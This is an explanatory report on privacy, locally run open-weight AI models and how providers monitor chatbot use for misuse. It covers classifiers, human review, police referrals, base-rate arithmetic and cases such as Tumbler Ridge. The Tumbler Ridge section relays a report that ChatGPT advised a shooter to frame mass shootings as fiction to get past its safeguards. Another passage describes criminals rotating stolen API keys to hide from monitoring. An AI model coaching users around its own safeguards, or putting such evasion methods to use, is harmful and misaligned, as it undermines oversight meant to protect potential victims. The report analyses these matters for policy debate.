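# Privacy demand, locally run AI models and the limits of provider monitoring

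## Where a model runs decides who can watch its use

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models catch misuse largely by examining what people type and how the models respond. This practice, called provider monitoring, combines automated scanning with staff review, and it depends on the text passing through the company's computers. Many capable models can now run elsewhere because their developers publish them as files that anyone can download. A person with a powerful enough computer can use one without an internet connection.

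Monitoring can help a provider notice someone planning an attack or producing child abuse material, and sometimes the provider chooses to report that user to the police (a police referral). The same monitoring also covers everyone who asks about a lump or an arrest. If it worries enough of them into running models at home, the provider can no longer monitor them, including any who mean harm. Engineers and governments have proposed several ways to restore that visibility, including built-in access for the authorities, checks on the user's own device, and hosted services whose operators cannot read the text. Whether any of these works without restricting civil liberties more than people should accept is a dispute carried over from encryption policy.

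### Weights, prompts and inference

A language model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Inference is the calculation that uses the weights to produce an answer to the user's text, or prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if its weights are publicly available for download. People often call these models "open source", though that term properly requires more, such as the training code and data. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private.

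Whether a model is open-weight or closed determines who may hold a copy, but not where the copy runs. Either kind can be hosted, meaning that it runs on a company's servers and users reach it over the internet. A local model is an open-weight model running on hardware the user controls, so no outside company sees the prompts.

Where a model runs matters because the computer running it needs the prompt in a usable form. On ordinary servers, this means that whoever operates them can access the text. End-to-end encrypted messaging is different because the company only has to deliver the scrambled message, and only the sender and recipient hold the keys to read it.

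### One question in four places

Suppose someone has chest pain after taking an illegal drug and asks a model whether the pain is dangerous. In asking a medical question, they also admit to a crime. Most questions reveal nothing like this, so *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, advises people to weigh the privacy risk of each task. Summarizing last season's television is less risky than researching human rights abuses.

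The table shows what happens to the drug question under four arrangements. One uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its contents.

| Arrangement | Who can read the text | Who can keep it | Whom a court can compel | Who can block the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
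| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | The host, and any go-between that passes the request on | The same companies, each under its own rules | The same companies | Each company, from its own service only |
| Hosted model inside a TEE | By design, only the user | By design, only the user, unless the software in the TEE releases a copy | The operator, which should hold little beyond account records and encrypted text | The operator, by closing the account or through a filter inside the TEE |
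| Local model | The user, and anyone with access to the device | The user, often through automatic chat logs | The user, usually through seizure of the device | Nobody outside |

On a closed service, a user's question reaches the developer's servers in readable form, and software there can scan it before and after the model answers. How long the developer keeps the text depends partly on the contract. OpenAI offers some business customers zero data retention, and on its team and enterprise plans it removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. VentureBeat reported that US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang imposed such a requirement on 13 May 2025, ordering OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. Those users were not parties to the case, a copyright suit brought by The New York Times.

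Governments can also request user data from providers. OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2026) is to disclose it to them only on valid legal process, or when the company believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. For the text of chats, legal process normally means a warrant. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) takes recent cases as a sign that US federal policy is to get one, though it notes that xAI lists a subpoena among the kinds of process it may accept. The number of requests is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received 75 such requests and handed over data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI (2026) also answers valid civil requests for user data from private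 litigants. US law, as Anthropic explains to its users, lets the government request that a provider preserve data for 90 days before any disclosure, so an agency can have chats preserved while it prepares its paperwork.

Investigators do not need to know who wrote a prompt before seeking records. In 2025, they served OpenAI with a warrant to identify the account behind particular prompts. Stanford CIS (2025) asked afterwards how well the company could search its records for a given prompt when the warrant names no account, and how far back. This is the worrying case for the person with chest pain, because an investigator can search a store of everyone's questions without having a suspect.

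The same person could instead put the question to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, through an American host. DeepSeek would not see the question. *Privacy and security*, the policy page of one such host, Together AI, states that model developers have no access to requests sent to the models it runs on its own servers. Together AI itself does have access. By default, it stores prompts and answers and may use them to improve its products, until an administrator switches storage off.

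Open-weight models can still be monitored when a company hosts them, and some of this monitoring already happens. Sometimes two companies can monitor the same request. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to many different hosts through a single interface. It keeps no prompts by default, but it screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including those from customers who have chosen zero retention, and it may keep what it flags for human review, reporting and legal preservation. Each host then applies its own rules. OpenRouter labels one group of hosts "safety retention", which means they may keep any prompt and answer, but only to prevent abuse.

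This arrangement differs most from a closed service in the effect of a ban. A developer can cut a user off from its closed model, but a user banned by one host can move to a competitor that runs the same weights. The competitor's version may be slower, more expensive or limited to shorter inputs, which would inconvenience a banned user but hardly stop them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found enough variation of this kind in request logs and price data to treat each host's version as a separate service.

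With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the prompt travels encrypted and is readable only inside the sealed part of the processor. Before sending anything, the user's device can check a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running there, a procedure called remote attestation. The model inside may be closed or open-weight. A court can still order the operator to hand over what it has, but if the TEE works as designed, that should not include the question about the drug.

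A local model removes the operator. The user downloads the weights once, and after that the prompts never leave the machine, though a record of them may remain on its disk. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran ten scripted prompts through three popular programs for local models on clean Windows and Linux systems, shut the systems down and searched the disks. LM Studio had saved all ten prompts and answers, with timestamps. Ollama had saved what the user typed at its command line but none of the answers. llama.cpp left no prompts on the disk when used interactively. Murtuza assumed a suspect who did not encrypt the disk or shred files, so a careful user would leave less evidence.

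Even a careless user of a local model is better hidden than a customer of a hosted service in one respect. Police must suspect somebody before they can seize a laptop, and they have no central store of prompts to search first. Nobody can cut off the user's access, either. Websites that distribute weights can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues observe that this is a significant obstacle to casual malicious users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

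Some people run downloaded weights on cloud machines rented by the hour, which falls between running a model on their own hardware and using a provider's hosted service. The cloud company does not ordinarily receive a log of prompts, but it controls the hardware and can end the contract.

### Open weights on other people's servers

Users can make local copies of open models, and Blankvoort (2026) argues in *The benefits of open-source AI* that this is the most obvious way such models protect privacy. The open-weight adoption figures that newspapers quote show very little about how many users make these copies, yet writers on open models often treat "open" as if it meant "private".

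Late in 2025, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) put the open-weight share of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on OpenRouter at about one third. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that this share rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Every one of those tokens passed through OpenRouter and then through one of the 131 inference providers on its platform, so the rise does not measure use that no company could watch.

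The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share there rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports 56% for August. Vercel's July figure counts only four developers, all of which serve their own models. Their customers are in much the same position as OpenAI's, because the company that made the model also receives the prompt. Vercel attributes the choice of model first to the needs of the task and then to price.

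Much of this use stays on servers because the models are too large for home computers. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, but its 2.8 trillion parameters are far more than a home computer can hold.

Token counts are also a poor measure of what individual people do. By November 2026 software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its responses. In October the average agent request used 86,200 tokens, about 25 times the roughly 3,500 in a request that appeared to come from a person. A large shift in tokens could occur because a few thousand companies changed the model behind their software, even if no private individual changed anything.

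The data also err in the other direction, because gateways record only the traffic that passes through them. Mozilla.ai, a company that builds tools for open models, points out in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters run well on ordinary computers, and that OpenRouter's data miss all such local use. It thinks wide local use for jobs like translation and summarising is "highly probable", which is a reasonable guess. Mozilla.ai's own software can report usage from a laptop to a central dashboard, so even local inference sometimes leaves a record elsewhere. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026), who compiles adoption data from across the field, calls the existing measurements "incredibly imprecise". Published totals for open-weight use thus overstate how much use is beyond monitoring, by an unknown and probably large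 amount, and also leave out the local use that really is beyond it.

### From monitoring to unseen misuse

The worry about privacy and safety depends on a chain of events. Users learn that a provider monitors them, and some become afraid. Some of the fearful users switch tools, and some of those who switch start running models locally. Some of these local users misuse the model, and a provider that would have noticed the misuse no longer does. Displacement is the shift of use from a monitored service to an unmonitored one because of the monitoring itself.

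The number of people displaced is a product. If *N* people use monitored services, then

displaced users = *N* × *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

where *a* is the share who know about the monitoring, *b* the share of those who fear it, *c* the share of the fearful who change tools because of it, and *d* the share of the changers who choose a local model. Products of this kind shrink fast. With invented values of 60%, 50%, 20% and 10%, the result is 0.6% of users. If any one of the four is close to zero, so is the total, however alarming the other three look.

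Each link can fail by itself. Users may never read the policy that describes the monitoring, or may read it and not care. Frightened users may stay where they are and stop asking. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful reading or speech because they think someone is watching. It is a real harm, but it doesn't move anyone to a local model. Those who do leave may pick another hosted service with a better promise about retention, and the new host can monitor them if it chooses. A person who does switch to a local model may be harmless, like the one with chest pain, or may be dangerous but show signs that the provider would have missed anyway.

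The people who matter for the last link are not average. Someone planning a crime has more reason than most to find out about monitoring, to fear it, and to put up with a slower model at home. With 90%, 90%, 50% and 50% in the same formula, again invented numbers, about 20% of such people end up on local models. A survey showing that few ordinary users switch would therefore be weak evidence about people planning crimes. Providers would also lose little ability to detect crimes if many worried but law-abiding people switched.

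A provider can also lose sight of use when people run models locally for reasons other than avoiding surveillance, such as saving money or working on a train. Relaxing the monitoring would not bring these people back.

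## How providers detect misuse and report users

When a user moves to a local model, the loss in safety depends on how well the provider's monitoring worked. Providers publish an outline of their monitoring systems but withhold most of the details. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process stage by stage, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a broadly similar one.

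### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI uses several kinds of scanning software. Classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories, such as threats of violence. Blocklists catch fixed terms, and reasoning models can interpret longer passages. For images, hash-matching computes a short fingerprint of each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. It seldom makes a mistake, but it can recognise only images that somebody has already catalogued. Text is harder to judge because a novelist and someone planning a shooting might write the same sentence.

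OpenAI notes that a message that looks harmless by itself can be worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. It therefore examines users' behaviour as well as their words, and looks for banned users who return under a new account.

A company can only find a pattern in conversations it has kept. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for software developers allowed it to keep logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days, but it had little past data to review for the businesses to which it offered zero-retention contracts. That year, Anthropic could keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Once a human reviewer had read a Gemini chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user had deleted it. Google exempted Workspace business customers from that review. These periods may have changed since.

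When OpenAI's software flags content, a reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks at the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case for closer review. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. It calls them "trained personnel" but does not specify whether they work for OpenAI or a contractor. Many users would want to know this before discussing their health or marriage. Consumer guides such as Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* now warn users that a person may read their conversations.

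The usual penalty is a ban, although Anthropic also lists warnings and suspensions. OpenAI may also close a person's other accounts, and it lets people appeal. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for this stage. The table shows those for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the two halves of 2025, which come from updates in August (Anthropic, 2025) and January (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
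|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

These totals are a poor guide to the number of dangerous users, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or connecting from countries it does not serve, and it gives no breakdown. The low success rate of appeals does not show that the bans were accurate, either. In late 2025 there was about one appeal for every 28 bans, and people who are wrongly banned may find it easier to sign up with a competitor than to appeal.

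### The arithmetic of rare threats

Very few of a chatbot's users are planning serious violence, so even a good classifier will be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a service has one billion users and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, is a serious threat. Its classifier flags 90% of those people, a rate called its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, which is its false-positive rate. Then

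true flags = 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

false flags = 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

precision = 9,000 ÷ 1,009,000 ≈ 0.9%

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. For each dangerous person the software finds, it also flags about 111 harmless people. It misses 1,000 dangerous people in total.

Reviewers then have to find 9,000 dangerous people among a million. At five minutes per account, this would take about 84,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people. A large company could afford that, but reviewers also make mistakes, which is a harder problem. If they recognise 90% of the real threats and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless users, they send forward 8,100 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones. A provider that reported everyone sent forward would be wrong more often than right, even though its software and staff were very accurate by ordinary standards. This is a good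 reason for OpenAI's practice of investigating the most serious cases a second time, against structured criteria, before it contacts anyone.

Requiring a second flag on the same account can greatly improve precision. If the two flags are statistically independent, 8,100 of the dangerous users will receive both (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9), but only about 1,000 of the harmless ones will (999,990,000 × 0.001 × 0.001). Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%, but the system now misses 1,900 dangerous users rather than 1,000.

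Real flags, however, are rarely independent. A thriller writer whose kidnapping scene sets off the classifier will probably set it off again. If 30% of the harmless users flagged once are flagged again for the same innocent reason, about 300,000 of them remain on the list and precision is only 2.6%. Simply counting flags would therefore mostly pick out harmless people who often write about dark subjects. A second signal helps most when harmless people seldom produce it, such as when someone who has made a threat then mentions buying a gun.

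### When a provider calls the police

US law leaves most of these decisions to the company. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, explains that the Stored Communications Act generally bars communications services from giving customers' data to the government. The Act allows disclosure, but does not require it, when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. Van Dort finds no US law that compels a provider to report a credible threat. Federal law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes such reports to the police. Providers have no duty to search for the material. Van Dort would extend compulsory reporting to serious threats, which raises civil-liberty objections.

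OpenAI says it contacts the police when there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company made more than 200 such referrals between July and September. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is probably fewer than one user in a million. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries' police it contacted, how many referrals led to an arrest, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Nobody outside the company can therefore estimate what share of the referrals were warranted. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to including those figures.

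Referrals are separate from cases in which the police contact the provider first. OpenAI counted 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, it received ten and disclosed data in response to one.

OpenAI cites the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil as an example of a useful referral. According to the press account that Rijo summarises, the man allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see whether the replies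 discouraged him or continued a fictional story.

OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, describes a man in Florida who repeatedly gave ChatGPT detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system detected the plans, the company informed the FBI, and police arrested him.

Anthropic has also reported users. In October 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) described the arrest of a woman in Florida over messages to Claude. According to the arrest report, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote in the report that Anthropic's software monitors for key phrases and threatening content. They wrote that the software passed her messages to human reviewers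 because they were so severe, and that the reviewers reported them. Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law that makes it a felony to threaten a mass shooting or terrorism in writing. The sheriff said she told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

Almost all of that account comes from the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled her conversation, although the company's general description of its safeguards fits the arrest report. Anthropic's policy on government requests waives the need for legal process in emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death. Its privacy policy, as Constantin reports, also allows it to share data with police when it believes this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". A user who read only the first policy would expect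 fewer referrals than the second allows.

Anthropic did confirm an earlier referral. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a San Francisco Standard story about a man who told Claude one Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and meant to use it on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September police had neither arrested nor charged him. Brinsa thinks the company was right to act in both cases, but he objects that it has never published who decides, how fast, or against what threshold. Speed deserves as much attention as accuracy, because four days is a long time if the threat is real.

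### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother, her younger brother and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa, and O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, then explained in a letter to the minister for AI what had happened at each stage.

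The scanning software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. About a dozen employees looked at the posts, according to press reports that Van Dort cites. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the rules and banned her. It did not refer her to the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

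OpenAI has since lowered that threshold, apparently before the shooting, as the dates in the letter suggest. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had refined its criteria "several months ago", with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A conversation can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today. She did not mention OpenAI re-examining accounts it had banned under the old criteria, and the company approached the police about the June account only after the attack. OpenAI seems to have applied the new threshold only to new flags, leaving its earlier decision on that account in place.

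The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off OpenAI's service. She opened a second account, and the company's system for recognising banned users who return did not catch her, so she did not need a local model or even a competitor's service. OpenAI found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. If the company had linked the two accounts, her return would have been a second signal of the kind that harmless users seldom produce.

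Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also mentions a report in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to avoid its safeguards. A person who follows such advice is much harder for a classifier to distinguish from the thriller writer. The judge also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, a chatbot company could not rely on the Act to limit what it may tell the police or to protect it when it gives them information.

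No one knows whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. It would have reached the police eight months before the attack, but OpenAI's reviewers did not think the person was about to act. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, told reporters that such companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The Canadian Press reported that in late October 2026 the company was contesting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner for documents related to the case.

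In another lawsuit, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". She alleges that staff reviewed the account the next day, including chats that named people he was targeting, but that the company warned none of them. The allegations describe the same weak point as the Tumbler Ridge case, which is that people have to decide what the software's findings mean.

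### What monitoring has caught

Providers send outside authorities far more reports about child sexual abuse material than about violence. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, so this is not a count of offenders. Anthropic's numbers are much smaller but rose from 613 items in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. In August 2025 Anthropic described only hash-matching against known images, and by January 2026 it had added classifiers, which can also find new ones.

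Public evidence of fraud, hacking and propaganda comes mainly from the threat reports that the companies publish after closing accounts. Anthropic (2025) described banning people who used Claude to get and keep jobs under false pretences, and a criminal who used it to develop and sell ransomware. OpenAI's February 2026 report, summarised in NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), covered accounts belonging to romance scammers, influence operations and people linked to Chinese law enforcement. In August, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) acknowledges the campaign apparently reached only small audiences.

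The largest set of cases with a published count is 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026), 560 of the accounts were used to get AI help with writing malware. Only 54 were used to get its help with moving through a network after breaking in, a later stage of an attack that takes more skill. These cases were hand-picked and are a tiny fraction of all the accounts Anthropic banned, since it bans more than 832 in an average day.

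Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them serious. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic's investigators worked out that two of these operators were undergraduates in Hunan province, and that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A provider that investigates a user can evidently learn a great deal about them, which is useful against spies but also worries other users.

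A provider may catch an operation too late to prevent its harm. By the time Anthropic banned affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, the affiliates had stolen more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records. The bans may have spared later victims, though nobody can count them. Anthropic also cautions that it chose the cases in its threat report because they were notable and new, so they are not a guide to ordinary misuse. A threat report cannot include operations that the provider never noticed, and without an estimate of those, the share of misuse that monitoring detects in practice is unknown.

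Criminals have already found ways to hide while using hosted models. A business that builds on Claude identifies itself with an API key, a long password that its software sends with each request. Thieves collect these keys from badly secured websites and apps, and the provider attributes the thieves' activity to the keys' owners. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that his requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Account history, which helps so much in the calculation above, is misleading when the person using the account has stolen the key.

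OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. Each provider then sees only its own part of the operation, and none of them can see steps that run on a local model.

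## What earlier privacy tools show about fear and switching

The public learned only recently that AI companies report some users to the police, so researchers have had little time to measure the reaction. They have had more than a decade to study how people reacted to the documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), took from the agency. The documents, which newspapers began publishing on 6 June 2013, described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

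People who learn that someone may be watching them can say less, switch to another tool, or carry on as before. Few people appear to have switched after 2013.

### Saying less

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker compared Google searches in the United States and its ten largest trading partners before and after the disclosures. The 282 search terms came from a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tracks on social media, Google's most popular searches of 2013, and a list of embarrassing topics drawn up by people at a start-up incubator. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend.

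Searches for the riskier terms fell further than searches for the safer ones after 6 June, according to a statistical model with separate baselines for each term, country and week. Google's index of search volume runs from 0 to 100 and averaged 13 in these data. On that index, terms with an above-average risk of government trouble fell by about 2 points across all eleven countries and by 3.3 points in the United States. Marthews and Tucker summarise the overall fall as roughly 10%. They found no effect when they ran the same test on a made-up date in June 2012, so a seasonal dip is an unlikely explanation.

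Some headlines implied a much larger change than the 10% estimate. When an early version of the paper appeared, StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. The DHS list is also an imprecise measure of what frightens people, because it includes words such as "agriculture" and "symptoms". Raters gave its terms an average score of only 1.62 out of 5 for the risk of getting into trouble with the government.

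Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked at reading instead of searching. He counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects from the terrorism part of the DHS list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. Because traffic might have been falling anyway, Penney also used a segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

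views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the monthly growth beforehand, β₂ is the immediate jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in growth afterwards.

With all 48 articles included, the immediate drop was 995,085 views, or over 30% of the May total, and the later trend did not change significantly. But the article on Hamas had drawn very heavy traffic during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney excluded it, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, just under 25%, and growth of 41,421 views a month became a decline of 26,092 a month. His evidence for an immediate chilling effect holds either way, but his evidence for a lasting one depends on excluding that article.

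The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an otherwise admiring review, identifies a weakness in the page counts, which cover only desktop computers at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift would lower the later trend even if nobody was afraid, though it would not easily explain a sudden drop in June. Over a longer period, to 2019, views of these articles seem to have returned to their earlier growth rate, and versions in five other languages showed no comparable drop. The longer series combines two sources of page counts, so the recovery is uncertain too.

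Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 out of 5, which is below the middle of the scale, but Penney takes it as a sign that people would avoid the topics.

All these before-and-after comparisons could reflect something else that happened in the summer of 2013. A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a news article on a sensitive subject, and whether the article mentioned the tracking of people's data was decided at random. One article was about a new abortion ban in some US states, and the version that mentioned tracking was about women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

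Reading the tracking version lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion online by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they both felt comfortable searching for the subject and pasted in a link fell by 13%, and the odds that they felt comfortable answering a personal question fell by 23%. These effects are small, but the treatment raised people's sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, because most of them already felt watched. The experiment is good evidence that reminders of surveillance cause some self-censorship, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how much a real scandal would cause.

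Threats may have a larger effect when they are more personal. In a later survey by Penney, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, people said that of several hypothetical situations, government surveillance and legal notices addressed to them personally would deter them most. If chatbot users are similar, news of an arrest over messages to Claude should frighten them more than a paragraph in a privacy policy.

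A chilling effect could also mislead the provider. If users keep their accounts but stop asking about frightening subjects, it would see fewer flags and might conclude that misuse had fallen.

### Switching tools

Tor is a free network that hides which websites a person visits by relaying their traffic through several volunteers' computers. The *Washington Post* listed it first among five ways to stop the NSA from spying on its readers. Even with that publicity, US use rose by at most 10%, or 15,000 people, and was significantly higher only in the third to fifth weeks after Snowden's disclosures, according to Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*. An increase of 15,000 people is fewer than one in 10,000 American internet users.

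Tor's worldwide user numbers rose much more dramatically, but they were a very bad measure of public fear. Marthews and Tucker note that Tor grew from under 1 million daily users to over 5 million during the summer and autumn of 2013, then settled at 2 to 3 million. Preibusch attributes a huge jump that September to criminals misusing the network, and the Tor Project blamed a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers. Download counts for open-weight models need the same caution, because they include automatic downloads by companies' servers.

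Some privacy tools were growing for reasons other than the PRISM news. Anonymox, a browser add-on that hides a user's internet address, more than doubled its US users in 2013, to over 200,000. Preibusch found no spike after the news once he allowed for that growth.

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, did better. Its public counter showed fewer than 2 million searches a day before the disclosures and about 4 million by the end of 2013. A 2020 study by Rosso and others, described in a review by Festic and colleagues, found a clear upward break in DuckDuckGo's traffic in June 2013, using data through the end of 2015. The gain lasted, but DuckDuckGo was still very small. Marthews and Tucker report that it had 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013.

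The largest rush to a privacy tool came in January 2021, when the messaging service WhatsApp asked users to accept a new privacy policy. Many feared that its owner, Facebook, would read their messages, but it could not, because they remained end-to-end encrypted. As the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained at the time, the dispute was over other data, such as phone numbers and records of use, and WhatsApp had first given Facebook access to several kinds of it in 2016. People were alarmed by a notice on their screens, although the actual risk had changed little.

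Figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, which htxt reported, show what people installed between January and April 2021:

| App | Installs, January–April 2021 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 172.3 million | −43% |
| Telegram | 161 million | +98% |
| Signal | 64.6 million | +1,192% |

Signal's increase is so large partly because it started from only about 5 million installs. Installing Signal also doesn't mean someone stopped using WhatsApp, which had about 2 billion monthly users at the time and passed 3 billion in 2025. Telegram also kept growing and announced 1 billion monthly users that year. Signal publishes no regular count of active users, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its new users stayed.

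Many of the anxious users who chose Telegram moved from a service that could not read their messages to one that could. Telegram encrypts messages end to end only in "secret chats", which users have to start deliberately, and it keeps ordinary chats on its servers in a form it can access. Choosing a hosted open-weight model out of fear would be a similar mistake.

Aarhus University, summarising research by Carla Griggio, describes the episode as a great migration "that didn't really happen". It attributes this mainly to network effects (a messaging app is useful only if one's friends have it) and to differences in what the apps can do. People also disliked losing control over which contacts were on which app. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Privacy matters but there's more to WhatsApp's story* similarly concludes that it was "almost impossible to completely abandon WhatsApp".

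More recently, people in the UK turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location from websites by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. On 25 July 2025, British law began requiring pornography sites and some other platforms to check visitors' ages, for example with an identity document or a face scan. Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups from the UK had risen by more than 1,400%. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, later estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November. By those estimates, about a third of the increase remained in November.

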